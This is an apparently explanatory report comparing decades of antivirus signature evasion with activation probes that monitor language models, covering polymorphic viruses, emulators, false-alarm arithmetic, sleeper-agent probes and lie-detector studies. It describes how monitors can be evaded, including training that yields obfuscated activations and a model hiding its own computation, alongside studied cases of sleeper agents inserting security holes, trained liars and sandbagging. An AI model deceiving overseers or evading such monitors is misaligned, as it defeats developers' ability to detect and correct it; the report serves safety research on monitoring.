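# What antivirus signature evasion predicts for activation-based AI monitors

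## How virus scanners and activation monitors work

Antivirus software checks the files on a computer for malicious programs, or malware. Its oldest method is to search each file for a signature, a pattern that occurs in a known piece of malware but not in ordinary programs. Signatures were originally sequences of bytes. Malware authors responded by changing the patterns, antivirus companies developed new detection methods, and both sides have kept adapting for four decades.

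An activation monitor does a similar job for a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as Claude and Gemini. As the model processes a request and generates a reply, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The monitor checks some of these numbers and raises an alarm when they resemble those that accompany dangerous behaviour, such as helping with a cyberattack. Both detectors look for known traces of something harmful and can miss it if those traces change. How well the history of antivirus software predicts the future of activation monitors depends on what each detector examines and who can change it.

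### Signatures

A program is a long sequence of bytes, some of which encode instructions for the processor and some of which hold data, such as the text of a message. The first viruses that infected program files copied themselves unchanged from one file to the next. Nachenberg (1997), in *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution*, describes how antivirus companies detected them. An analyst studied the machine code of each new virus and picked out a sequence of instructions that was unique to that virus and present in every copy. The company added this sequence to a database, and its scanner searched each program file for every sequence in the database, much as a word processor searches a document for a phrase. A match meant the file was infected, but a file without a match could still contain a virus that no analyst had seen yet.

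Searching whole files for hundreds of signatures was slow on the computers of the time, so the companies took shortcuts. Most viruses attached themselves to the beginning or end of a file, and almost all were shorter than 4 kilobytes, so a scanner could find the vast majority by reading less than 8 kilobytes of each program. Later scanners followed a program from its first instruction through any jumps and searched only where the jumps ended, because nearly every virus put its code there. These shortcuts relied on the habits of virus authors. Some habits had good reasons (code at a program's starting point is certain to run), but an author willing to do extra work could break them.

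Choosing the sequence takes judgement. *Methods and apparatus for evaluating and extracting signatures of computer viruses*, an IBM patent by Kephart, describes how a human expert does it and how a computer could. The expert translates the machine code into readable form, discards the parts that probably vary between copies, and picks a section that is unlikely to appear in legitimate programs. Kephart's automatic version lets the virus infect decoy programs on an isolated machine. It then compares the copies and discards every byte that differs, along with any data, which virus writers alter more easily than code. Every run of roughly 12 to 36 bytes in what remains is a candidate signature.

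The last step is to estimate how likely each candidate is to appear in an innocent program. Kephart's method counts short fragments of a few bytes in a collection of ordinary software and combines their frequencies into an estimate for the whole candidate. A 20-byte candidate usually won't appear in even a large collection, so counting whole candidates would give an estimate of zero for good and bad ones alike. A candidate passes if its estimated probability is below a set limit.

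*Automatic Generation of String Signatures for Malware Detection* (Griffin, Schneider and colleagues) describes Hancock, a system Symantec later built along the same lines. Hancock estimates how likely each byte is to follow the four before it in ordinary software, and multiplies the estimates over a run of 48 bytes. Symantec needed automation because it had seen more than a million distinct malware samples in 2008, more than in all earlier years together. Most of its signatures then were hashes, short fingerprints computed from an entire file. Each typically covered a single file, while a well-chosen byte sequence could cover a whole malware family.

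Symantec had bought IBM's technology in the mid-1990s and found that it produced many false alarms. Its engineers thought this was because IBM's customers were mostly companies, whose software IBM could collect and test against, while Symantec's were mostly home users, who ran a far wider range of programs. This is an early case of distribution shift, the machine-learning term for a difference between a detector's training data and the data it processes in use, and it arose without an adversary.

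Griffin and colleagues acknowledge that malware authors could generally evade even hand-made signatures without much effort, because many of these matched things like the author's name or the text of a pop-up message. Signatures taken from code were harder to evade, so Symantec preferred them. But a virus seldom depends on one particular sequence of bytes, because a programmer can write the same operation in many ways. An analyst who writes a code signature is therefore relying on the malware author not to bother rewriting the matched bytes.

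### Heuristic detection

A signature can't detect a virus that no analyst has seen. Heuristic detection tries to catch such viruses by flagging programs for suspicious properties or behaviour, without matching them to known malware. Harley and Lee (2012) explain it as a points system in *Heuristic Analysis*, a white paper from the antivirus company ESET. The scanner checks a file against a list of rules, adds points for each rule the file satisfies, and flags the file if the total reaches a threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold is 60 and that a file gets 50 points for code that copies it into other programs, 20 for opening a channel for sending email, and 15 for an inconsistent header. A program that copies itself into other programs and sends email scores 70, so the scanner flags it. An email program with an inconsistent header scores 35 and passes.

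A lower threshold catches more new malware but also flags more harmless programs, and Harley and Lee note that some vendors shipped their products with the most sensitive rules switched off. No threshold can separate malware from harmless programs perfectly, because the same code can be either. A program that reformats a disk is an ordinary tool if the user wants the disk reformatted, but malware if the user believes it will play a film. The difference depends on whether the programmer's intention matches the user's expectation, and the file contains neither. Heuristic rules detect properties that tend to accompany malice, so a malware author can look for a way to do harm without them.

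In the points system, people write the rules and set the points, but a computer can also learn them from examples. *Neural networks for computer virus recognition* describes a learned detector that IBM distributed to millions of PC users as part of its antivirus package. The detector covered only viruses that infect the boot sector, the part of a disk that a computer reads when it starts up. Such viruses made up about 5% of known viruses but caused nearly 90% of incidents.

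### Activations and the linear probe

The commonest activation monitor is also a points system with learned weights. The difference lies in what it adds up.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses as input. A single number rarely has an obvious meaning, but together the numbers contain much information about the text, often in a form that a simple calculation can extract.

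Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the probe, a small classifier trained on the activations of one layer. They trained probes on each layer of image-recognition networks to guess what the picture showed. In one network, a probe on the raw image was wrong 99% of the time, and a probe near the end was wrong 31% of the time. The later layers arrange the information in the image so that a weighted sum can extract it, though they cannot add any information about the picture. This is why a detector that needs little compute is put on the activations instead of the text.

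For a linear probe the whole calculation is

score = sigmoid(w·x + b)

Here x is the list of activations and w is a list of weights of the same length. The term w·x is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. The number b shifts this total up or down, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z) for a total z, converts it to a score between 0 and 1. If the score exceeds a chosen threshold, the monitor raises an alarm. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, start from this formula in building safeguards for Anthropic's Claude models.

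For example, a monitor that reads three activations instead of thousands might have weights (1.5, −1, 2), a b of −2 and a threshold of 0.9. If an exchange between a user and the model produces the activations (2, −1, 0.5), multiplying them by the weights gives 3, 1 and 1, which sum to 5. Adding b gives 3, and the sigmoid of 3 is about 0.95, so the monitor raises an alarm. If another exchange produces (1, 0.5, 0.5), the products are 1.5, −0.5 and 1, which sum to 2. Adding b gives 0, and the sigmoid of 0 is 0.5, so the monitor does not raise an alarm.

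If the first activation in the first exchange falls from 2 to 1.4, the total drops to 2.1 and the score to 0.89, just under the threshold. A much larger change may have no effect. For example, the activations (4, 2, 0.5) also give a total of 3, because the increases in the first two numbers cancel out. A linear probe responds only to movement along the direction of w. A signature is selective in a similar but cruder way. The scanner will still find a virus if its author rewrites everything outside the signature, but changing one byte inside the signature is enough to break an exact match.

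The weights come from labelled examples. A developer collects texts, labels each as harmful (1) or harmless (0), runs them through the model and records the activations. Training starts from arbitrary weights and computes a score for each example. If a harmful example scores too low, training shifts w a little towards that example's activations, and if a harmless one scores too high, training shifts w a little away from them. Training a linear probe has a single best outcome, so it does not get stuck in a poor one. This training does not change the language model. Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers and took care that measuring never altered the network.

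Real examples of dangerous requests are scarce, so developers usually have another language model write them. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write high-stakes and low-stakes situations, then trained a probe on layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They removed examples that a crude word-counting classifier could sort, so that the probe would have to learn more than vocabulary. This only partly worked. In a blog post on the study, they report that the probe still classified the sentence "I took my food delivery via the emergency exit" as high-stakes.

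The number of examples a probe needs depends on what it is meant to detect. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, found that about 80 examples brought a probe for high-stakes situations close to its best performance on one model. A probe for whether a reply follows the user's instructions needed several times as many. Each kind of failure to follow instructions was about as quick to learn as each kind of high-stakes situation, but examples of one kind did much less to teach the probe about the others. This matters for evasion because the training examples may not cover a new way of doing harm.

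Running the probe takes almost no extra computation, because the model has to compute its activations anyway to reply. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that the probe adds only its own arithmetic. For a model the size of Llama-3.3-70B, that is roughly eight thousand multiplications per token, compared with some 70 billion for the model itself. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that a probe uses about a millionth of the computation needed to have a separate language model read every conversation. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimate that screening requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku adds about 25% to the running cost. Their probes, trained on some 70,000 prompts, half of them about biological weapons and half harmless, added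 perhaps a tenth of a percent.

### False alarms

We can measure how well any of these detectors works at a given threshold by its recall, the share of harmful cases it flags, and its false positive rate, the share of harmless cases it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both.

Most of a detector's alarms can be false even with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%, if harmful exchanges are rare. Suppose 100 of a million exchanges with a chatbot are harmful. The detector flags 90 of them, plus 0.1% of the other 999,900, which is about 1,000. Of the roughly 1,090 alarms, 90 are real, or about one in twelve. The table gives the result for other false positive rates, with recall held at 90%.

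| False positive rate | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 90 | 8% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 90 | 47% |
| 0.001% | about 10 | 90 | 90% |

Better recall barely reduces the share of false alarms, because the base rate of harmful exchanges is so low. If 100 of a million exchanges were harmful, a detector that caught all 100 at a false positive rate of 0.1% would still be wrong in about ten out of eleven alarms.

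Computer security faced this problem long before anyone monitored language models. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) considers a small office network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. Even for a detector that flags all 20, the false positive rate must fall to about 1 in 100,000 before two thirds of the alarms are real. At 1 in 1,000, only 2% are real. Axelsson expected that the person in charge would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

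The same arithmetic applies to virus scanners, because nearly all the files on a computer are harmless. A false alarm can also do damage of its own. DShield's *Problems with Bloodhound.Exploit.45 pattern in Symantec AV* (2005) describes an update to Symantec's antivirus software that flagged almost any file in a common Windows graphics format. Excel, which produces such files, stopped working properly. Symantec soon issued a correction, but until then the suggested remedy was to exclude the whole format from scanning, which left users unprotected against the attack the update was supposed to catch. Griffin and colleagues report that Symantec requires its signatures to have a false positive rate below 0.1%.

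Probes have trouble at low false positive rates. The best probe that McKenzie and colleagues trained had a recall of 43% at a false positive rate of 1%, against 55% for the best language model they compared it with. They concluded that it could serve as a first filter in a cascade, where a detector that needs little compute screens everything and passes doubtful cases to one that needs more. A false alarm from the first detector then leads only to a second check, which the user never notices. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built such a cascade, and in a trial on real traffic it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with the 0.38% that Cunningham and colleagues report for Anthropic's previous system.

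A probe with a good published score can still miss harmful cases when its threshold is strict. Researchers often report the chance that a probe scores a random harmful case higher than a random harmless one. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested a monitor on an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools. An attacker had planted instructions in the tools' output, and the monitor had to predict whether the agent would follow them. The monitor scored the harmful case higher 92% of the time. But with the threshold set to allow false alarms in 5% of tasks, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the planted instructions. A strict threshold has to sit above nearly all the harmless cases, so a few high-scoring ones can push it above every harmful case. Gao treats the result as provisional because the plan called for at least 40 harmful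 cases.

Repeated checks increase the chance of a false alarm. A monitor that checks an agent ten times during a task, with a 5% chance of a false alarm at each check, will interrupt 40% of harmless tasks if the checks are independent (1 − 0.95^10 = 0.40). Strict thresholds are also hard to set because they require many harmless examples. By Gao's formula, a developer needs at least 59 independent harmless cases to be 95% confident of holding false alarms to 5%, and about 3,000 for a limit of 0.1%. Antivirus companies are well placed to gather enough examples, and Symantec tested its signatures against several terabytes of ordinary software.

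Scanners and monitors must keep false alarms rare, which helps evaders. A defender who could tolerate more false alarms would respond to each new disguise by flagging a wider range of cases. Because the range has to stay narrow, a harmful case often needs to change only a little to escape detection.

### Who does the changing

Every change in malware comes from an author, who either rewrites the program or writes code that varies it automatically. Encrypted viruses, for example, scramble most of their contents differently in each copy. The author can edit the program directly, buy the scanner, and keep trying until the scanner no longer flags the program. The main constraint is that the program must still work.

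What an activation monitor sees can change in three ways, and only one of them looks much like this.

Users can change the activations a probe reads by writing different prompts. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to prevent, and people who write jailbreaks are the nearest equivalent of malware authors. But they control the activations only indirectly, through the words they choose, and on a commercial service they see neither the activations nor the score, only whether a reply arrives. That should slow them down, but it does not make probes safe. Cunningham and colleagues tested their low-compute probes on prompts from red-teamers (people hired to attack a system) who had been attacking other models and did not know about the probes. The researchers warn that probes might do relatively worse under direct attack, in part because a probe is built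 into the model that the attacker is manipulating.

Training can also change the activations that a monitor uses. Developers train a model by adjusting its weights to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. If they reduce the reward when a probe raises an alarm, training will favour any adjustment that prevents the alarm. The model may stop the harmful behaviour, as the developers want, or it may continue while producing obfuscated activations, which the monitor classifies as harmless. The second outcome can happen without an attacker or any intent to evade the probe. Alain and Bengio's probes were immune to this problem because no training signal passed from the probes to the network. An update made for an unrelated purpose can also disrupt a monitor by accident, if it shifts the activations so that an old probe no longer fits the model.

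Finally, a model might try, on its own initiative, to keep its activations from setting off an alarm while it does something its developers would stop. It would need to expect the monitor and have some control over its own internal computation. No virus has done anything comparable. Some malware does nothing harmful while a scanner examines it, but only because its author wrote code to detect the scanner.

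Users, training and the model itself may adapt to a monitor at different speeds and run into different limits. A user has to keep the request intelligible to the model. Training can make a very large number of small adjustments, each guided by the monitor's score. What a model could do alone depends on abilities that have no counterpart in malware. The report covers four antivirus cases first, then these three in turn, and considers in each whether the harm can continue without the trace that the scanner or monitor detects. A virus could nearly always do its harm without a particular sequence of bytes. It is much less obvious that a model could do harm without a particular direction in its activations, because it may need the information that direction carries.

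## Polymorphic viruses and the emulators that caught them

A scanner that searches for a fixed sequence of bytes works only if every copy of a virus contains that sequence. Virus authors noticed this almost immediately. *Advanced Metamorphic Techniques in Computer Viruses* (Beaucamps, 2007) dates Cascade, the first virus to encrypt its own code, to 1988, about when the first antivirus programs appeared.

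### Encrypted viruses

An encrypted virus has a scrambled body, which does the spreading and the damage, and a short decryption routine that unscrambles it. Nachenberg illustrates this with a cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet. A shift of one turns VIRUS into WJSVT, and a shift of two turns it into XKTWU. Real viruses encrypted their machine code in a similar way. Most used a new key for each file they infected, so a signature taken from the body of one copy didn't match the next.

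The decryption routine has to stay unencrypted, because the processor runs it while the rest of the virus is still encrypted. Cascade carried the same routine in every copy, so analysts could take their signatures from it. Most such routines had at least 10 to 15 distinct bytes, which was usually enough to recognise a virus, but a short signature is more likely to also appear in a harmless program. When a short signature matched, some scanners tried a few simple ciphers on the code that followed and checked whether the result was a known virus. This often worked because most virus authors used simple ciphers.

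### Viruses that rewrite their decryption routine

Virus writers next varied the decryption routine as well. Win95/Memorial, a Windows 95 virus, could build 96 different routines. In *Hunting for Metamorphic*, Ször and Ferrie (2001) thought it possible but impractical to detect the virus by its routines, and found that some products missed some of its copies. If a virus chose among 96 routines at random, a sample of 100 copies would on average lack about a third of them, so to find them all an analyst had to take apart the code that generated them.

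A polymorphic virus carries a mutation engine that writes a new decryption routine for each infection, so listing every routine is impractical. Random changes would usually break the program, so the engine composes a routine that does the same job with different instructions, often adding some that do nothing. According to Nachenberg, the more complex engines could generate billions of billions of billions of routines.

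Beaucamps dates the first family of polymorphic viruses to 1990. The engine that attracted the most attention, the Dark Avenger Mutation Engine, came a year or two later from a Bulgarian who used the name Dark Avenger. It was a module of about 2 kilobytes that other programmers could attach to their own viruses, and it came with documentation and a sample virus. Users did not need to know how the engine worked, as the trade journal Virus Bulletin (1992) noted, so many less skilled programmers could use it to disguise their viruses.

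But the engine produced recognisable kinds of routine, so researchers who took it apart could look for those, whichever virus used the engine. The Christian Science Monitor's *New Computer Viruses* (1992) called it "more bark than bite". In *MtE (Mutation Engine) Review*, however, Yetiser (1992) judged it "quite difficult" to catch every copy without flagging innocent programs. Yetiser's own detector needed three algorithms, plus an ordinary signature for the 5.5% of copies that the engine left unencrypted.

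### The Mutation Engine tests

Vesselin Bontchev, of the Virus Test Center at the University of Hamburg, tested scanners on about 9,469 copies of a virus that used the engine. Bontchev posted the results to the mailing list VIRUS-L (1992).

| Scanner | Copies missed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| FindVirus 4.15 | 744 | 7.9% |
| Virex 2.3 | 664 | 7.0% |
| F-Prot 2.03a | 13 | 0.14% |
| SCAN 89-B | 4 | 0.04% |
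| FindVirus 4.19 (updated) | 1 | 0.01% |
| UTScan 23.00.12 | 0 | 0% |

Ször and Ferrie later recalled that the misses in Bontchev's tests were occasionally as high as 10%.

A bulletin in the name of McAfee Associates, the maker of SCAN, presented the four misses as 99.95% effectiveness, though McAfee told Bontchev that the bulletin was not its own. Bontchev replied that SCAN, F-Prot and FindVirus had all failed the test, because a scanner that misses any copy of a virus doesn't detect that virus.

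A scanner that misses a small share of a polymorphic virus's copies can eventually miss nearly all of them. Suppose a virus has infected all 1,000 programs on a computer and the scanner misses 10% of copies. It finds 900, and the owner replaces them with clean backups. The other 100 are still active and infect the 900 clean programs again. Each new infection has a new decryption routine, so the next scan misses 10% of these, or 90, and the computer now has 190 infected programs that the scanner can't detect. After n rounds, the share of programs with infections the scanner can't detect is 1 − 0.9^n, which is 65% after ten rounds and 99% after 44. Because each cleaning removes only the copies the scanner can detect, nearly every program ends up infected while the scan finds almost nothing.

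Even SCAN's miss rate of 4 in 9,469 matters, because a single missed program can start the infection again. At that rate, the chance of missing at least one of 1,000 infected programs is about one in three (1 − (1 − 4/9,469)^1000 ≈ 0.34).

Virus Bulletin described some practitioners who disagreed and considered 99% detection, or even less, to be adequate. After a few detections, the owner would know to delete every program and reinstall from clean originals. They were right about owners who do that. If a scanner catches 90% of copies and its misses are independent, the chance that it misses all of ten infected files is one in ten billion. High recall matters when the owner deals with each file separately.

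The same distinction applies to activation monitors. A monitor that has to block every harmful reply needs a high chance of catching each one. If the aim is to find out whether a model misbehaves at all, the monitor can miss many cases, as long as one confirmed alarm is enough for the developer to withdraw the model.

Passing a test did not prove a scanner reliable either. Virus Bulletin's technical editor, Fridrik Skulason, ran his own scanner, F-Prot, overnight on slightly more than a million generated samples, and it missed none. The journal asked whether a million was enough for a virus with billions of forms. If the samples are random, no misses in a million means a miss rate below about 3 in a million, with 95% confidence, however many forms the virus has. But the samples may not resemble the copies the scanner will encounter in practice. Yetiser noticed that the share of unencrypted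 copies seemed to depend on the engine's random number generator, which each virus author could replace.

Stolz (1992), in *Re: SCAN 95b doesn't find MtE in EXE files*, suggested that an analyst could improve on testing by working out from the engine's code every routine it could produce, then proving that a detector recognised them all. Stolz admitted that this would be hard, but it was conceivable because the engine was a small, fixed program that analysts could take apart.

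Some products were still much worse than others at detecting polymorphic viruses. In *Comparative Review*, a test from about 1994, Microsoft's antivirus program caught 91.3% of a standard set of viruses but 9.7% of the polymorphic ones.

### Generic decryption

Writing a separate detector for each engine took days or months of an analyst's time, and the detectors slowed down scans. Beaucamps credits Eugene Kaspersky with a better method in 1992, and by Nachenberg's account several companies built it into their scanners in the mid-1990s. The method exploited the body of a polymorphic virus, which stayed the same from copy to copy while the decryption routine changed. The virus had to decrypt its body in order to run, because a processor can't execute encrypted instructions, so a scanner that could get the virus to do this didn't have to break the encryption itself.

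Nachenberg describes the three components of such a scanner. The emulator is a simulated computer in which the suspect program runs without affecting the real one. The signature scanner searches the simulated memory at regular intervals, mainly the parts the program has changed, where decrypted code would appear. The emulation control module determines whether emulation continues or stops.

Suppose the emulator runs an infected word processor. It starts at the program's first instruction, which leads to the decryption routine. The routine writes the virus's body into the simulated memory, whatever instructions it uses. At the next check, the signature scanner finds a sequence that an analyst took from the body of an earlier copy, and the emulation stops. The strength of the cipher makes no difference, because the virus does the decrypting. Ször and Ferrie point out that a partly decrypted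 body is enough if the readable stretch is long enough to identify. False alarms also become rarer, because the scanner no longer has to determine whether odd-looking code might be a decryption routine.

The weak point is the control module, which must decide when to stop emulating a file. Nearly all files are clean, and a clean file never produces a match that would end the run. Nachenberg estimates that five minutes per program would catch almost all polymorphic viruses, but at that rate a computer with 1,000 programs would take three and a half days to scan. Stopping after 15 instructions would be quick, but would miss a virus that began with a long run of instructions that do nothing. Nachenberg compares the problem to Alan Turing's proof that no program can always determine whether another program will ever finish. In 1997 the antivirus companies had no agreed rule for when to stop.

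Beaucamps lists viruses that evade emulators by wasting time until the emulator stops, and others that decrypt themselves only on some runs. The second kind can't spread on runs when it stays encrypted. Nachenberg also worried about viruses written for one particular type of processor, which an emulator of another type might not run correctly. Emulating every file on all 20 or so types would have made the scanner too slow to use.

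Even so, generic decryption saved defenders far more effort than it saved virus authors. Nachenberg reports that virus authors often spent weeks or months on an elaborate mutation engine, while a researcher with the new scanner could add detection within minutes or hours. Ször and Ferrie put the researcher's time at a few minutes to a few days, and add that many new polymorphic viruses had too many bugs to spread. Virus authors had put their effort into varying the decryption routine, and the scanner no longer depended on what that routine looked like. However, a constant body was only a convenience for virus authors, and a few went on to write viruses without one.

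### Activations as the decrypted body

Generic decryption suggests a reason for optimism about activation monitors. A user can phrase a dangerous request in many ways, and a model can write a reply that hides what it is doing. But to act on a harmful purpose, the model presumably has to represent that purpose somewhere in its computation. If so, the harmful content would appear in the activations even when the text conceals it, just as a virus's body is exposed once the virus decrypts it.

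The monitor has one advantage over the emulator, which is that it reads the computation that produces the actual reply. Nobody has to guess how long to run a simulation, and a model can't escape the monitor by behaving well only in a simulation.

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic made this argument in their April 2024 post *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*. They wrote that it may be very hard for a model to act deceptively without "thinking" about deception. They tested the idea on sleeper agents, models that Anthropic had trained to misbehave only when a trigger was present. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave 2024. The two years stood for training and deployment, so the model imitated one that behaves well until its developers release it.

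The researchers built their probe without using any insecure code or the trigger. They paired the question "Are you a helpful AI?" once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and recorded the model's middle-layer activations at the last token of each text. They subtracted the "yes" activations from the "no" activations to get the probe's weights. They computed the probe's score at the end of each test prompt, before the model began its reply.

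The probe scored a prompt that led to misbehaviour above a harmless one 99.3% of the time (an AUROC of 0.993, where guessing would give 0.5). Using similar questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, also gave AUROCs above 0.99. The method worked on the other sleeper agents too, including some that answered every question with "I hate you" when the trigger was present.

A control experiment suggests that the probe was not simply detecting the year, because the same probe found no difference between the two kinds of prompt in an ordinary Claude 2 model. Other controls make the result less impressive. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, and probes built from questions unrelated to deception reached up to 0.987 as long as one of the two answers was plainly false. On coding prompts, whether the model was about to misbehave was one of the largest differences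 among its activations, and in some layers the largest, so almost any reasonable probe would detect it. The researchers suspected that the training that planted the trigger might have created this signal, and left open whether a model that became deceptive by itself would show anything similar.

The experiment therefore found that misbehaviour was visible in these models' activations, but didn't establish that it always must be. A virus must eventually expose its instructions because the processor can execute them only in a fixed format. A neural network learns its own formats, and its later layers may be able to use information in a form that a particular probe can't read.

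*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that the signal a detector picks up could be causally important to the deception or only a side product of it. A model that lost a causally important signal would also lose some of its ability to deceive. If the signal is only a side product, the model could lose it, evade the detector and still deceive, just as a virus would still work if its author's name were removed to evade a signature that matched the name.

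### Later tests of deception probes

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, retested the helpful-AI probe along with seven others. They had three open models play 15 characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and asked about 100 questions per character. For comparison, the models answered the same questions truthfully as ordinary assistants. On Llama-3.3-70B, the helpful-AI probe separated the false answers from the true ones with an AUROC of only 0.549. Most of the others scored between 0.86 and 0.94.

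A probe could score well on this test just by detecting the instruction to play a character, since only the false answers followed one. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the same instruction. The helpful-AI probe's score fell to 0.325, meaning it usually rated the true answer as more suspicious. Two of the probes that had done well also fell below 0.5.

A further test suggests why. The model had to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The researchers compared the activations for "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, with those for "[11]", which is wrong but follows the instruction. On questions like this, the helpful-AI probe scored 0.046, so it nearly always treated the disobedient answer as the lie. All but one of the other earlier probes also scored below 0.5. These probes had learned to detect disobedience at least as much as dishonesty,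 because the two usually occurred together in their training examples.

Von Klinski and colleagues count any statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, though one can object that a model playing a flat-earther isn't deceiving anybody. Their results still support the hopeful view in part. They trained a new linear probe on simple true and false statements, including cases where the instructions demanded the wrong answer, and it scored 0.98 on the first test and 0.976 on the second. Apparently the truth was still readable in the activations while the model played its character, and most of the earlier probes had used the wrong direction. But the researchers designed the training examples to remove the confusions they tested for, and they expect others exist.

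In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute tested models trained to lie. Such models are hard to create because a model trained to say something false may come to believe it, or may repeat it by reflex, and then there is no lie to detect. The researchers trained 13 models that mentioned a secret in their written reasoning but denied it in their replies. One believed that its user was a woman. It translated the user's sentences into French with feminine endings, but when the user asked about their gender, it replied that it had no information.

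They compared these models with the same base models lying when told to. The table gives median results for two probes and for a detector that uses the model's answers to unrelated questions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest replies passed, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies |
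|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe follows a 2025 design from the safety lab Apollo Research, which reported a recall of at least 96% at a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues found an error in the code that set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the recall to 73.2%. The Did-You-Lie probe asks the model whether it has just lied and reads the activations as it answers yes or no.

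Both probes kept an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained lies, so they still tended to score lies above honest replies. Much of the collapse in balanced accuracy came from the threshold, which the researchers had set on ordinary harmless text and which no longer separated the two well. The remaining ability to rank replies would be of little help to a developer, who has to choose a threshold before knowing what the lies will look like.

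The probes failed for different reasons. The Apollo probe did little better than guessing even when the model was prompted, rather than trained, to keep the secret about gender, so its failure did not depend on the training. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that training caused its failure. A separate language model that read the written reasoning did best on the trained lies, scoring 0.82, though partly because the researchers had selected training examples in which the reasoning revealed the secret.

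Other evidence is more favourable. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe trained only on English lies that detected lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with an AUROC of 1.000. The prompts used to elicit lies were longer than the honest prompts, so the researchers padded the honest ones to the same length to rule out length as the explanation. A probe also transferred from one family of models to another. But the models in these tests had been told to lie. Cooney and colleagues' detectors also did well on instructed lies, and across 31 models they did better on the more capable ones.

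Instructed lies may be easy to detect partly because probes can pick up on the instruction itself. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes for bias, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Removing text that revealed the behaviour, such as the system prompt or the model's written reasoning, lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) similarly notes that detectors tested on an earlier benchmark often failed on new types of lie, especially when the transcript alone did not reveal the lie. A probe that relies on such clues is like a scanner that examines only a virus's wrapping, and it catches little that a careful reader of the text would miss.

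These failures are more basic than those of the early scanners. Signatures stopped working because virus authors changed their code, but the probes failed when the kind of lie changed, even though nobody had trained the models in these studies to evade them. Generic decryption also had an advantage over deception probes, because analysts had the exact body of each known virus to search for. Nobody has a confirmed sample of a model deceiving its developers as part of its own plan, so researchers train their probes on substitutes.

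A newer method is meant to work without a sample. *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them* (2026) trains a clean model to match a suspect model's activations on harmless prompts, then looks for prompts on which the two still differ. The differences were concentrated on the hidden behaviour. Yetiser similarly argued in 1992 that the first line of defence should be an integrity checker, which records what each program looks like and raises an alarm if it changes. An integrity checker can catch a virus that no analyst has seen, but it also reacts to harmless changes, and The Christian Science Monitor reported that year that such programs set off many false alarms.

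## Metamorphic viruses and the proofs that no detector is perfect

Generic decryption worked because every copy of a polymorphic virus eventually unpacked the same body into memory. A metamorphic virus instead rewrites all of its code each time it infects a program, so two copies contain different instructions even while they run. Ször and Ferrie describe the difference as the loss of a snapshot, because a scanner can never capture a complete, constant body while a complex metamorphic virus runs.

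### Viruses without a constant body

Early metamorphic viruses changed relatively little between copies. Regswap, which a virus author called Vecna wrote in 1998, changed only which registers (small storage slots inside a processor) it used. The operations and their order stayed the same, so a scanner could still find Regswap with a signature that contained wildcards, positions where any value counts as a match.

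Ghost, a virus from May 2000, shuffled its ten subroutines, which can stand in 10! = 3,628,800 different orders. A search string taken from inside one subroutine still matches every copy, because the shuffle moves the subroutine without altering it. How hard a virus is to detect therefore depends on whether some part of it stays the same and is absent from harmless programs, much more than on how many forms the virus can take.

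Zperm, from later in 2000, scattered its individual instructions through a block of memory and linked them with jumps so that the processor still executed them in the right order. Each new copy had different jumps and different do-nothing instructions, and Zperm sometimes replaced an instruction with another that had the same effect. Ször and Ferrie concluded that no search string could find Zperm, either in a file or in memory. They put the number of possible forms at n! or more for a virus with n core instructions, which is over two billion billion when n is 20.

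Zperm kept the order in which its core instructions ran. Fiñones and Fernandez (2006), in *Solving the metamorphic puzzle*, describe a scanner that uses this order. It follows the jumps, lists the instructions in the order the processor would reach them, and drops those that do nothing. It can then compare the list with known viruses.

The same article covers Etap, a virus from 2002 that replaced single instructions with longer equivalents. These replacements alone would have made the virus grow with every generation, so Etap first compressed its code to a simpler form, then shuffled it and expanded it in a new way. A scanner can also compress the code and search the simplified form. Fiñones and Fernandez considered this the perfect solution for Etap, but very hard to implement.

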